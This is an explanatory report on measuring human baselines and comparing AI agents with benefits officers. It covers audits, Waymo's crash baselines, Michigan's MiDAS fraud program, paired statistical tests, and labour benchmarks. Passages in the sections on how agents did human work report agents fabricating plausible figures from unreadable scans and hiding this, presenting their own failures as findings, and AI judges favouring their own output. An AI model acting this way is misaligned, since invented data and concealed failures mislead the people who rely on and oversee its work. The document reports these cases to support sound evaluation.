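The process with its checks and appeals is usually the right baseline for a launch decision, because it is what claimants get today. The expert's 97% still indicates how much room for improvement there is. The average can hide wide differences between officers. If the ten officers range from 82% to 97%, the agent would do better than some and worse than others, so its effect depends on whose cases it takes over.

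Published tests of AI use very different baselines. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. Each expert had first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field. If the office did this with pairs of officers who were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, its baseline would be 99%. That is higher than the accuracy of either the individual officers or the office, because nobody can tell in advance which of two differing answers is right.

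*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing the AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This sample suits questions about general human abilities, but it would be a poor choice for a benefits office, since most of those adults have never read the benefit rule and the agent would beat them easily.

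Developers may describe a model as scoring "above human average" without defining how expert the people were, so readers often can't tell what kind of person the model outperformed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cites a 2025 paper by Wei and others on this problem. Under the standard, developers should describe who the people were, how the testers recruited them and elicited their performance, how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's.

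Many published tests lack even a human score. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that these are gaps in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful.

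### When nobody is sure of the right answer

An audit needs correct answers to compare with the officers' decisions. When a claimant's rent goes up, the benefit rule usually gives a single amount. But if a claimant's partner stays with her four nights a week, two experienced officers may disagree about whether he belongs to the household.

The office can have two reviewers decide each case separately, without seeing the original decision, and then compare their reasons when they disagree. This comparison clears up slips such as a misread date. The remaining disagreements are about the rule itself, and the office can refer them to its lawyers or record them as unsettled.

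In a hypothetical audit of 400 cases, reviewers found that the officers decided 352 correctly and 32 wrongly, and could not settle the other 16. The officers' accuracy is therefore between 88% and 92%, a range twice as wide as the office's margin. Leaving out the unsettled cases would give a single figure of 91.7%, but it would exclude some of the hardest cases. It is better to report the range and to treat the same cases as unsettled when the agent decides them.

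Adding reviewers does not always produce agreement. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 experts checked how software had classified simulated conversations between people and AI. On the measures that several experts reviewed, the software matched the majority verdict in 83% of cases. It tended to agree with the experts more on measures where they agreed more with one another, which suggests that some of the measures may be inherently contentious. As with the marking of letters, persistent disagreement about one type of household would suggest that the rule is too vague.

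Reviewers who come from the same office may also share its mistakes. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and the officers made the same mistakes in those cases, officers who were right 90% of the time would match the reference answers 95% of the time. An equally accurate agent whose errors were unrelated to the reviewers', and whose wrong answers never matched theirs, would match in 85.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.95). The audit would show a gap of 9.5 points between the officers and an equally accurate agent. Real errors will overlap less neatly, but the office can reduce the problem by including at least one outside reviewer, such as a welfare lawyer or an officer from another city.

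### Errors that nobody reports

An office without an audit might estimate its errors from complaints and appeals, which makes almost any process look good. In the example, officers handle 20,000 changes a year and get 2,000 of them wrong. Suppose 1,200 of these errors underpay claimants, one in four of whom complains, and the other 800 overpay claimants, only one in 50 of whom tells the office.

complaints = 1,200 × 0.25 + 800 × 0.02 = 316

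The complaints file would show an error rate of 1.6% instead of the true 10%, and underpayments would make up 95% of the recorded errors instead of the true 60%. If the office tested an agent properly but counted staff errors only from complaints, the agent would look several times worse than staff with the same true error rate.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of closed cases, most of which nobody has questioned. With a sample of 400, a measured rate of 90% is accurate to within about three points. The office would need almost 3,500 cases to get within one point.

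### How Waymo's researchers measured human drivers

Road-safety researchers have had to build a baseline for human driving from incomplete records, because they can't draw a random sample of driving and look for crashes in it. Their method is more developed than anything in the literature on office agents. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) set it out for the driverless-taxi company Waymo in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They all worked for Waymo, but they used public data, so others can repeat the calculation.

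They began by restricting the human record to driving like Waymo's. They took police-reported crashes from 2022 in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, kept only cars, light trucks and vans, and left out highways, which the driverless service did not yet use. Each restriction changed the result. Nationally, the crash rate on ordinary streets was 19% higher than on all roads. San Francisco's rate of injury crashes was 3.3 times the national rate, so the national rate would have been much too low a baseline for a car in San Francisco.

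They also had to count in the same unit. A company records how often its own cars crash, but national statistics often give the number of crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the rate per mile is 78% higher if you count vehicles instead of crashes. Dividing crashes by miles therefore makes human drivers look much safer than they are. Scanlon and colleagues found this error in five earlier publications.

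Unreported crashes were the hardest part. The US government estimates that drivers do not report about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries to the police. To correct for this, researchers divide the number of recorded injury crashes by 0.68, the share that is reported. This correction raised the national rate from 1.21 to 1.76 crashed vehicles per million miles.

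For minor crashes the correction is much less certain. The estimate that 60% go unreported comes from a telephone survey, insurance records and other sources. A study that followed drivers with cameras and sensors estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes serious enough to report went unreported. Correcting the recorded number means multiplying it by 2.5 under the first estimate and by 6.25 under the second. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the rate for crashes of any severity both ways and got 8.9 and 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles.

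They recommend using more serious outcomes, such as crashes in which an airbag opens, because drivers report those more often. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants.

Waymo now adjusts the baseline further for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human baseline, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the baseline would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The gap is large enough that Waymo's rate is lower with or without the correction, but a correction of that size could erase a two-point difference between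 an agent and a team of officers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, instead left the human records as they were and removed the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, although IIHS covered only 2021 to 2024.

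In San Francisco the reduction for all reportable crashes was just 35%. Missing data on human drivers' crashes may explain part of this. California police don't have to report damage-only crashes to the state database. In the data Scanlon and colleagues used, 68% of crashed vehicles in San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix's county, so many minor crashes by human drivers in San Francisco are probably missing.

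Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and tired ones, because it wants to know how its service changes current road safety. In other research it has used an unimpaired, attentive driver, which is closer to an expert baseline. No one knows how many miles people drive in that condition, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The baseline also has to change when the work does. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extended it to freeways.

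The benefits office needs the same kind of matching. The officers' 90% accuracy could be an average of 92% on rent and household changes, 75% on self-employed income and 77% on ended claims, weighted by the office's mix of work. If the agent will handle only rent and household changes, its accuracy should be compared with 92%. The two error rates also need the same unit. If claimants report an average of two changes a year, officers who get 10% of changes wrong make one error a year for every five claimants, so the annual error rate per claimant is twice the rate per change.

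### Fraud decisions in Michigan

In a case that predates AI agents but serves as a warning, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to identify fraud by claimants and assess penalties. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

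| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People also cite a figure of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases. The 85% figure is based on more cases.

Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The agency reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, roughly 44,000 cases. An office that judged the program by its appeals would have missed most of these errors.

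The table can't show how much better people are than software, because the program started every case and the agency did not choose at random which ones an investigator would see. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so these decisions may have rested on better information. The totals cover only findings of fraud, so they don't show how much real fraud the program or the investigators missed.

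The 44% is more instructive because a person had been involved in all of those cases. The agency explained the reversals in an interim count, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned money in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. If it was the only fault in those cases, the reversal rate without it would have been about 13%.

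The faulty rule had remained despite staff involvement. An audit against the agency's own practice would have passed these decisions, and two investigators who both averaged the wages would have reached the same answer. Testers therefore have to take reference answers from the law and check the office's usual practice against it.

A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was right. The agency reversed the wage cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often slow to do. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Many of these findings would have counted as correct in a test of overpayment alone but wrong in a test of fraud.

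The benefits office needs a figure for the process the program replaced, but none of these totals covers fraud decisions from before October 2013. They therefore don't show whether the program did worse than that process. Appeal statistics can't supply the figure either. In the year to September 2016, when staff were again making the fraud decisions, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. But people appeal when they think they have a good case, and they often bring facts to the hearing that the agency never had.

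### The manual and the work

State auditors later criticised the same agency for failing to document properly how it processed claims. According to WXYZ, a Detroit television station, the auditors believed this led to inconsistent decisions and contributed to a high number of appeals. When a written procedure is incomplete, staff fill the gaps in different ways.

Even a complete manual can describe work that nobody does. Under the benefits office's manual, an officer reads the message, checks the tenancy and household records, calculates the payment and sends the notice, which takes about ten minutes. In practice, one case in five doesn't add up, and the officer spends another 15 minutes on the phone to the claimant or a landlord. The true average is therefore 13 minutes:

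10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13

The accuracy figure also depends on these calls. If the office takes its time and cost from the manual but its accuracy from real decisions, it will compare the agent with an officer who reaches 90% accuracy in ten minutes, which no officer does, because the manual leaves out the calls. An agent that can't make phone calls may do well on the clear cases and guess at the rest, and an office that had only read its manual would not know why.

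The office can find such steps by following perhaps 50 cases from the message to the letter, using the time stamps in its systems and an observer who sits beside the officers. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a common definition of a task as "the smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome". The observer lists the tasks at that level and notes which ones depend on the results of other tasks. The list should include tasks such as calling a landlord, checking a private spreadsheet of rent ceilings, or asking the colleague who knows about students, even if the officer leaves no record of them.

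Some departures from the manual are improvements and others are bad habits. An officer who skips the household check saves two minutes and sometimes gets the payment wrong. The baseline describes the process claimants face, so it has to include her cases as they are. Whether the agent should copy any of these practices is a separate decision.

### When staff know about the study

People may work differently when they know someone is measuring them, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. Officers in the benefits office might take more care over the test cases, or slow down because they expect the results to determine how many of them keep their jobs.

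A special test can also take away things that people rely on. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about pictures. Most questions had two possible answers. Accuracy was 67% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and six beat those who had time to look.

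Even the more generous conditions did not measure the best that people can do. On the V* benchmark, which asks about small details in large pictures, participants reached at most 61%, although the published human score is 99%. The two tests used different formats and questions, but Kang and colleagues also suspect that some details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size, and they recommend letting people zoom in. An officer tested without her usual second screen, or without the colleague at the next desk, is at a similar disadvantage.

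The office can avoid most of these effects by measuring accuracy on cases that officers closed before anyone announced the study. It can then use the special test for what old records don't contain, such as agreement between two officers on the same case. If officers score 94% in the special test and 90% on the closed cases, extra care is a likely reason for the difference, provided the cases are equally hard. An agent that scores 92% would then be more accurate than officers in their everyday work, but less accurate than officers under observation. The everyday figure is the one that matters to claimants, though the difference of 4 percentage points shows how much accuracy the office might gain by giving officers more time.

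Observation is more likely to distort time measurements, because old records rarely show how long an officer worked on a case and the office has to time current work instead. The office can run the time log for a couple of months and discard the first weeks, when people are most aware of it. It should also promise not to use the log to assess individuals, and keep that promise.

### Work that nobody does yet

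In the survey by Pan and colleagues, about a quarter of the builders who answered the question on comparisons said that no meaningful baseline existed. An office in that position should first check whether the work is new. If an agent replaces a mix of staff, old software and shared documents, the office may be unable to measure each part, but it can still measure the whole process from request to result.

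For work that is truly new, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires developers to explain why a human baseline would be inappropriate or infeasible and to provide another point of comparison. As well as experts, *TasteVal* includes a deliberately weak solution for comparison, which any serious attempt should beat.

The benefits office might want an agent to search its files for claimants who are missing a supplement for a disabled child. Nobody looks for these claimants now, so compared with doing nothing, any household the agent finds counts as a success. A simple database search, which a programmer could write in a day, is a more demanding comparison. To compare the two, the office has two officers check 300 random files by hand. They find 30 households that should have the supplement (the results are again invented).

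| Method | Entitled households found, out of 30 | Other households flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Database search | 18 | 12 |
| Agent | 24 | 16 |

The agent finds six more households than the search but would send four more mistaken letters. The office would be paying for that gain, which is only a rough estimate because the sample has just 30 entitled households. The officers' review also provides a first human baseline, including how long the work takes by hand and how often the two officers disagree.

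The office still needs its fixed limits on harm, because an agent can beat a weak alternative and still be unacceptable. Waymo also treats these as separate questions, using the human baseline to measure its cars' effect on the roads and a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. In the search for missing supplements, a claimant who gets a mistaken letter only has to make a phone call, so the office might tolerate quite a few such letters. If the same agent could also stop a payment, the office would have to set a strict limit on wrongful stops, even though there is no human error rate for comparison.

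## Comparing the agent with workers on the same cases

An audit of last year's cases might put the officers' accuracy at 90%, and a test this spring might put the agent's at 92%. That would not show that the agent is better, because last year's cases may have been harder. The office has to compare the officers and the agent on the same cases to rule this out.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Statisticians call this a paired design because every case produces a pair of results. The archive already holds the officers' decisions, made under ordinary conditions before anyone announced a study. The tester only has to run the agent on each case, using a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the officer's decision. If the office's baseline includes checks and appeals, the agent's decisions need the same checks.

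Giving the agent the same information as the officer is harder. In one case in five, the officer phoned the claimant or a landlord, and the agent can't repeat that call a year later. If the officer wrote down what she learned, the tester can release her note when the agent asks the right question. Giving the agent the note at the start would make the test too easy, because noticing missing information is part of the job. If nobody wrote anything down, the office can create a new version of the case, with a colleague playing the claimant and answering both the officer and the agent from the same sheet of facts. Dropping these cases would be simpler, but they are probably harder than average, so the test would then be easier than the real work.

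The agent and the officers should also have the same tools, except for any the agent will lack once it is deployed. Officers should have their usual calculator and manual, and the agent should have its own access to both. But if the agent will have no way to contact claimants once deployed, it should have none in the test either, so that the results reflect how it would perform without that contact.

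People who mark the results should not know who produced them. This matters for letters, but hardly for payment amounts, which code can check. The tester can put every letter into the same template, remove names and times, and shuffle the letters. Graders may still recognise the agent's prose, so after marking they should guess who wrote each letter. If they are right 80% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, their marks may partly reflect their opinion of AI. A language model used as the judge can also be biased. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

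### How many cases the office needs

In a non-inferiority test, the office must show with reasonable confidence that the agent does not fall short of the officers by more than the margin.

Suppose the office would accept a shortfall of three percentage points, one more than its actual margin, and that the agent and the officers are in truth both right 90% of the time. The office uses a one-sided 5% test, so an agent exactly three points worse than the officers would pass one time in 20. It also wants 80% power, meaning that an agent as good as the officers would pass four times in five. If each side decides its own random sample of cases, the number needed per side is

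*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)] / *m*²

Here *p* is the shared accuracy, *m* is the margin, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With these numbers,

*n* = 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.03² ≈ 1,240

For paired cases the formula needs only *d*, the share of cases in which exactly one of the two is right:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

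If the agent and the officers disagree in correctness on 10% of cases, then

*n* = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 690

The separate samples would need about 2,480 cases in total, compared with 690 for the paired design. Pairing reduces the number because the agent and the officers tend to make errors on the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on 18% of cases, and the paired design would need 1,240 cases, as many as each separate sample.

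The number of pairs required rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The office's actual margin of two points requires about 1,550 pairs. A better agent can be approved with fewer pairs, because its true advantage adds to the distance from the margin. If the agent's true accuracy were 92%, about 385 pairs would be enough even for the two-point margin. These figures assume a random sample, so an office that includes extra rare cases usually needs more pairs.

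Here is an invented result from 700 pairs.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 592 | 38 |
| Officer wrong | 32 | 38 |

The officers are right in 630 cases (90%) and the agent in 624 (89.1%), so the agent is 0.86 points behind. Only the 70 cases on which they differ contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error is approximately the square root of 70 divided by 700, or 1.20 points, and the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval is

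−0.86 − 1.645 × 1.20 ≈ −2.8 points

The agent passes with a three-point margin but fails with a two-point margin. An office that chose its margin after seeing this table could get whichever result it wanted, so it has to choose the margin before seeing the results. If the analyst ignored the fact that the cases were paired, the lower limit would be about −3.5 and the agent would fail with either margin.

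Finding "no significant difference" in a small test does not show that the agent is as good as the staff, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose the officers get 90 of 100 cases right and the agent gets 84, with ten cases that only the officers got right and four that only the agent did. An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference, but the lower limit for the agent's accuracy minus the officers' is about −12 points, so the agent could be much worse.

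### Three comparisons with professionals

Researchers have compared AI with professionals across many kinds of work. The best-known comparisons report a score instead of testing against a margin, and they use far fewer tasks than a narrow margin would require.

OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest to the blind design. It covers 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to economic output. An expert in the occupation compares a professional's finished product with a model's for the same request, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes one task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The task comes with a price list, but the person or model doing it must find the relevant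 World Health Organization standards on the web.

At the launch of GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Because this score counts ties as wins, it can be well above 50% even when the model is no better than the professional. If the two were equally good and experts called a tie 30% of the time, the model would win 35% and tie 30%, for a score of 65%.

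The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. It includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. When the index was released, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

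With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 21%. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. The newer agents ran for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a critic agent reviewed each product and sent it back for revision. An organisation that buys the model without this setup is unlikely to get the same result.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was calibrated on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the human evaluators' figures. It still mostly ranked the models correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge that can't open the 3D file will miss the difference. The same judge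 could help the benefits office compare two versions of its agent, but not decide whether either is good enough.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing a chart to planning an experiment. Each model had roughly what a new employee would have, including a workspace and a Google account, and got one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's researchers marked the results by hand against a rubric, a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every task.

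Hong published another round in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether they were as good as a person on that task depended on whether they were compared with a contractor or an employee.

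### Why their verdicts differ

How well a model compares with professionals can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals in GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The type of work partly explains the results. GDPval tasks include a clear request and most of the materials. The freelance projects include 3D design, video and audio, which require an agent to operate specialised programs and judge what it sees. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather context and decide what matters. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

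The scoring rule matters as well, even when the work is identical. Suppose every letter from the benefits office has to meet ten requirements, and the officers and the agent each meet any one of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent is then exactly as good as the officers, but its score could be any of these:

| How the office scores the letters | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| Average share of requirements met | 90% |
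| Blind preference, with ties split evenly | 50% |
| Share of letters that meet all ten requirements | 35% |

The officers would be scored on the same three measures. The 35% looks like a reason to reject the agent only if the officers' letters haven't been scored the same way.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's study have a weakness as guides to replacing staff, because neither measures how often human workers fail. In the index, the professional's product defines success, so the professional cannot fail. Epoch's 100% is the standard it expects of employees, who presumably fall short of it at times. Both still help show whether someone could use the agent's work without fixing it, which a preference score doesn't show. An expert might prefer the agent's letter to a worker's because it is clearer, even if both contain an error that would stop the office from sending them.

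For the benefits office, the most useful score is the share of cases that a team leader would sign without changes, measured for both the officers and the agent. If the office also wants partial scores, it can adapt the method of *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *UpBench* uses 322 simple jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experts wrote between five and 20 criteria for each job and labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Work that fails to meet a critical criterion is unacceptable.

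The office also can't assume that cases its officers finish quickly will be easy for the agent. On the freelance projects, agents succeeded about as often on jobs that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. They still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### How agents and people did the same tasks

A score also doesn't show how the agent reached its result. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents working on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software they liked. They also ran four agents on each task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human and 64 agent recordings.

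Wang and colleagues used a language model to divide the recordings into steps, then matched the steps of people and agents. The two groups followed similar broad plans, sharing 83% of steps and almost always taking them in the same order, but they used different methods. People moved between spreadsheets, slide editors and design programs, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even logos and slides. Wang and colleagues suggest that people check their work as they go when they can see it on the screen, whereas someone who produces it with code has to open the result afterwards to check it.

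The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the workers'. Some agents also hid their failures. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention this even in its reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the public company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other copies. An agent that had the same trouble with a claimant's tenancy agreement would find no public copy.

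If a benefits agent can't read a scanned tenancy agreement, it might enter a typical rent of 640, whereas an officer would ask the claimant for a better copy. The comparison should therefore include cases with unreadable or missing documents, and count only a question to the claimant as correct. Otherwise the agent would get credit for a lucky guess.

The agents were much faster and cheaper. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than the workers. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). The agents' costs exclude any checking by a person. If an officer's time costs $60 an hour, as in the invented benefits office, 24 minutes of extra checking per task would cancel the saving from either version.

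The study is small, and the agents date from 2025. Models have since become better at using a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records, which is close to the work of a benefits agent. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with a simulated running time of about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes a task. Wang and colleagues' remark that agents seldom use the screen may therefore no longer hold, but at 40 minutes a task an agent isn't necessarily faster than a person.

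Newer models are also no longer so cheap compared with people. On the Remote Labor Index, the spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models, while the average project was worth $600. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so if it had used its full allowance every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. The true figure must be lower, because most projects finished within the limit, but it still includes the cost of the failed attempts.

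Agents still conceal failures. GPT-5.5 was released after the study, and its bathroom picture shows the same kind of behaviour as the invented bills. No one has published a repeat of the 16 tasks with current agents, so there is no reliable estimate of how much less often they do this.

### When equal error rates do unequal harm

Even if the agent and the officers make equally many errors of equal severity, the errors may affect different people. Different officers make different mistakes, and an officer who misreads a date today will probably read it correctly tomorrow. Copies of one agent share a model and instructions, so if these lead to a mistake about shared tenancies, every claimant in a shared tenancy is at risk of that mistake.

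In one design task in the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, two of the three freelancers who built a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops. All the agents built pages for laptops only. A client who had used several of these agents for variety would have got the same omission from each.

Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 claimants, each of whom reports two changes a year, and that both the officers and the agent decide 10% of changes wrongly. In the table, the officers' errors are random, while the agent always errs on the same tenth of claimants, whose circumstances it misunderstands.

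| | Officers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Claimants with no wrong decision | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Claimants with one | 1,800 | 0 |
| Claimants with two | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent and the workers have the same error rate. The agent's errors harm fewer claimants, but it decides both changes wrongly for ten times as many. If a household can absorb one short payment but falls behind on its rent after a second, the agent does far more damage than the workers. If all the harm came from the first error, such as the worry and time of an appeal, the agent would do less.

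Real agents and officers are both less extreme. An agent's output varies from run to run, and officers who follow the same faulty rule repeat its mistakes, as happened with the averaged wages in Michigan. But replacing ten officers with one agent still removes most of the variation that might have exposed a shared error.

A random sample can easily miss a rare type of household that the agent always gets wrong. If that type accounts for one change in 1,000, the agent would make the same mistake for about 20 households a year once deployed. If ten officers handled these cases instead, at least one would probably get such a case right, and a colleague might notice that the results differed.

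A rule change can suddenly make an error far more common. If the office forgets to update the agent's instructions, the agent will get every affected case wrong once the change takes effect. Some officers would also miss the change, but probably not all of them.

An error that the agent repeats is at least much easier to trace than random human errors. After the office finds the fault, it can correct the instructions once and search the log for every claimant affected.

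The paired table is a good place to start. In the invented result above, 38 cases went wrong only when the agent decided them. If 25 of those involve shared tenancies, the agent probably misunderstands such tenancies, and the office could leave all of those cases to officers. If officers also got right every shared tenancy case that the agent got right, this division would raise the score on the 700 cases from 89.1% to 92.7%, more than either side achieved alone. The office would have to confirm the gain on new cases, because it chose which cases to exclude after seeing the results.

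### Whether people are the right yardstick

Some critics reject the comparison with workers altogether, and one objection is that human performance is too low a standard. The law entitles every claimant to the right payment, and a claimant who receives the wrong one is no better off for knowing that an officer would also have got it wrong. Software may also need stricter rules because of the scale at which it works.

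The office has to choose between the arrangements available to it. If it rejects an agent that is right in 94% of cases as not accurate enough, officers who are right in 90% will keep handling the claims. The agent must still meet the office's fixed limits on wrongly stopped payments and missed notices, however badly the officers perform.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson raise a different objection in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, a 2025 position paper that Yi and colleagues cite. They want evaluators to test people and AI solving tasks together instead of testing AI alone. A contest between agent and worker can favour an agent that imitates a person over one that makes a person more effective. But an office that gives its officers an agent to work with still needs its present staff as the reference point, to learn whether officers do better with the agent than they did before.

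After the launch, small losses in accuracy can accumulate if the office tests each new version of the agent only against the previous one. With a two-point margin, the first agent might be 88% accurate, the second 86% and the third 84%, and each could pass its test with luck. Drug-trial researchers call this problem biocreep. The remedy is to compare every version with the officers, but old human decisions become less useful as the rules change, and after a few years there may be no officers left who decide ordinary cases.

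The office could prevent this by continuing to give officers a random 5% of cases, or 1,000 a year, and running the agent on copies of the same cases. If one is right and the other wrong in 10% of these cases, a year of paired results would be enough to test against a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The officers would also keep enough practice to recognise a wrong decision.

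## Testing people and agent together

An office that deploys a new agent will usually have an officer check some of its decisions before they take effect, so what the claimant receives depends on both of them. Even if the office has precise scores for the agent and for its officers separately, it still has to measure how accurate they are together.

### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) define the "framing trap" as the failure to model the whole system in which people use a tool. Their example is software that scores the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that, with certain cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, the disparity between racial groups stays below some limit. But a judge sees the score and then decides whether to release or detain the defendant. If she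 follows the score only some of the time, the guarantee may no longer hold, and if she departs from it more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may be meaningless.

The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of the cuts the agent proposes are wrong, whether claimants write in their first language or a second (the office's figures are again all invented). Officers review every proposed cut and stop 60% of the wrong ones for first-language claimants, but only 20% for second-language claimants, whose messages are harder to check. Wrongful cuts that go through then make up 4% of the agent's proposals for first-language claimants and 8% for second-language claimants. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is the same for both groups.

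Selbst and colleagues go further, treating fairness as a property of social systems such as criminal justice, not of the software within them. They recommend drawing the system's boundary around people as well as technology. They concede that nobody can include everyone, and suggest including at least one technical and one social element. For the office, the minimum would be the agent and the officers who review its cases. An office can disagree with their view of fairness and still test the two together, since the result for claimants depends on both. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own, although it cites research in which judges did not consistently follow risk scores.

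A test that includes officers is still open to the "ripple effect trap", in which a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks more rigorous than a probation officer's opinion, or resist it because a private company produced it. Her response may also change once she sees such scores every day. A dangerousness score serves only one of at least seven purposes of punishment, but judges may give that purpose more weight at sentencing because it comes with a number. In the benefits office, a screen that counts approvals per hour could make an officer who phones a landlord look slow, and she might stop phoning. A two-week test would measure officers before they had adapted in this way.

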